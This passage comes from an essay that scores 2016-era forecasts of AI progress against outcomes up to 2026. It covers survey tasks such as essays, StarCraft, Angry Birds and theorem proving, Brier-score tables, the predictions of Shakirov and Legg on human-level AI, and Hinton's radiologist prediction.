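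There are also objections to calling the results publishable. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI, defends the norm that authors should understand a proof, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. Others told Planned Obsolescence that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. A journal would have good reason to reject a manuscript on either ground, but the survey asked about proving theorems, not writing or signing papers.

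### Essays, StarCraft and Angry Birds

The essay forecast was either badly wrong or exactly right, depending on how the survey worded the question. People who answered the other wording gave even odds that AI could write the essay by 2023, and GPT-4 earned its grade in history in March of that year. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which look for copied passages, and a newly written essay normally contains none. The survey didn't mention programs that try to recognize AI writing, which are a different tool.

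In StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in late 2018, but that version could see everything visible to its units at once. A version that had to move a camera around the map lost to the same player. By late 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. It never met the survey's condition of learning from video, because the game gave it each unit's type, position and health.

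Respondents were most confident about Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Small university teams have entered programs in a yearly contest, but no leading laboratory is known to have made a serious attempt. A simulator could supply unlimited practice, much as self-play did for AlphaGo, so the task may have been feasible for years. If so, respondents were right about what laboratories could do. The same might be true of StarCraft, although having to play from video alone is a real difficulty. Both tasks count as unmet here because nobody has shown otherwise.

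Laboratories lost interest in such games when language models became more useful. These models do play games, but differently from the specialized programs of 2016. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over months, and a newer Claude model finished a remake in about 50 hours in June. Pokémon waits for the player's next move and has been popular for decades, so these results show little about how well a model would play an unfamiliar, fast game after ten minutes of play. In the strategy card game Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

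### The Brier score after ten years

The forecasts for the 29 tasks have a Brier score of 0.34. Adding the three robot tasks (running was met, laundry and LEGO were not) leaves it at 0.34. The next table shows how much the score for all 32 depends on the disputed verdicts.

| Verdicts used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Main verdicts | 0.34 |
| Leaving out the ten disputed tasks | 0.34 |
| Reversing all ten disputed verdicts | 0.31 |
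| Deciding each disputed task in the respondents' favour | 0.27 |
| Deciding each disputed task against them | 0.38 |
| In their favour, and counting StarCraft and Angry Birds as met | 0.23 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the respondents did worse than that unless nearly every doubtful case is decided in their favor. Three tasks account for almost a quarter of the total squared error of 10.9. The Putnam competition and the theorems each add 0.90, and Angry Birds adds 0.81.

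The score doesn't depend much on the survey's wording. Levermore used the answers of people who gave dates for fixed probabilities. His method now gives a score of 0.33, compared with 0.21 in 2023, so the forecasts looked considerably better halfway through than at the end.

Respondents scored poorly partly because AI advanced faster than they expected. Their probabilities add up to 12.9 tasks, while AI achieved 22 by the main verdicts, or 15 without the disputed ones. They also failed to predict which tasks would come first. Their average probability was 40% for the tasks that AI achieved and 41% for those it didn't. If they had given every task 40%, their score would have been 0.30.

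The errors follow a pattern that Levermore noticed in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics. The forecast probabilities add up to five of the ten tasks in games and robotics, and AI achieved three. For the other 22 tasks, they add up to eight, and AI achieved 19, or 12 if the disputed ones are left out. Respondents seem to have expected the areas that were ahead in 2016 to stay ahead. At that time, AlphaGo and the Atari programs were the most impressive AI achievements, while language networks could barely write a sensible sentence.

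These results describe the median respondent. Some of the medians are based on only about a dozen answers, so a few different respondents could have changed several forecasts, but they would almost certainly not have closed the large gap for language and mathematics.

### The forecasts of human-level AI

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 1% chance within ten years, and it did not arrive. Laundry robots are still slow, which rules it out because the definition covers every task. The forecast adds only 0.0001 to a Brier score, but this is weak evidence for 1%, since a forecast of 10% would have added only 0.01 and one event can't show which was better. The same respondents gave 5% to the Putnam competition, so their low probabilities generally don't deserve much trust.

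Shakirov argued that superhuman AI was reasonably possible by 2026. Because he claimed only that it was possible, the forecast can't be proved wrong outright. He also expected human-level reasoning less than three years after a promising 2015 chatbot, but it had not arrived by 2018. He was right that networks would soon converse coherently and translate well, and he predicted how far language models would go much more accurately than most of his contemporaries.

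He mistakenly expected AI to reach human level once it had a few abilities, the last of which was reasoning. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet it can't run an ordinary project from start to finish. Planned Obsolescence says that planning a wedding with 100 guests is clearly beyond current agents, because they would have to deal with caterers, photographers and a seating plan for months without making a serious mistake.

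Legg's forecast has held up better because it allowed for a wide range of dates. Human-level AI, meaning a system that can do what people generally can, has not arrived, and his most likely year, 2025, has passed. But his distribution, measured from the beginning of 2012, reaches 50% almost exactly at the end of 2026, so half of the probability still lies ahead. Nearly half of that remainder falls between the beginning of 2027 and the end of 2030. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, the forecast will start to look too early.

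He was more clearly wrong in forecasting an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. The first good candidate was probably Gato, a single DeepMind network that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It appeared in May 2022, more than two years late.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton refused to predict AI in general more than five years ahead, but he made a famous prediction about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

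That statement combined a forecast about capability with advice about employment. The forecast was partly right, since programs now match radiologists at finding particular problems in particular kinds of image. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening supported by AI required 44% fewer readings by radiologists and found 29% more cancers.

The advice was wrong. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

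Besides analysing images, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans are needed, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. One study found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI reduced that part by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would save 16% of their working time. A 19% increase in scans would use up the saving, and faster, cheaper readings encourage doctors to order more scans. Hospitals could therefore adopt AI everywhere and still need as many radiologists as before.
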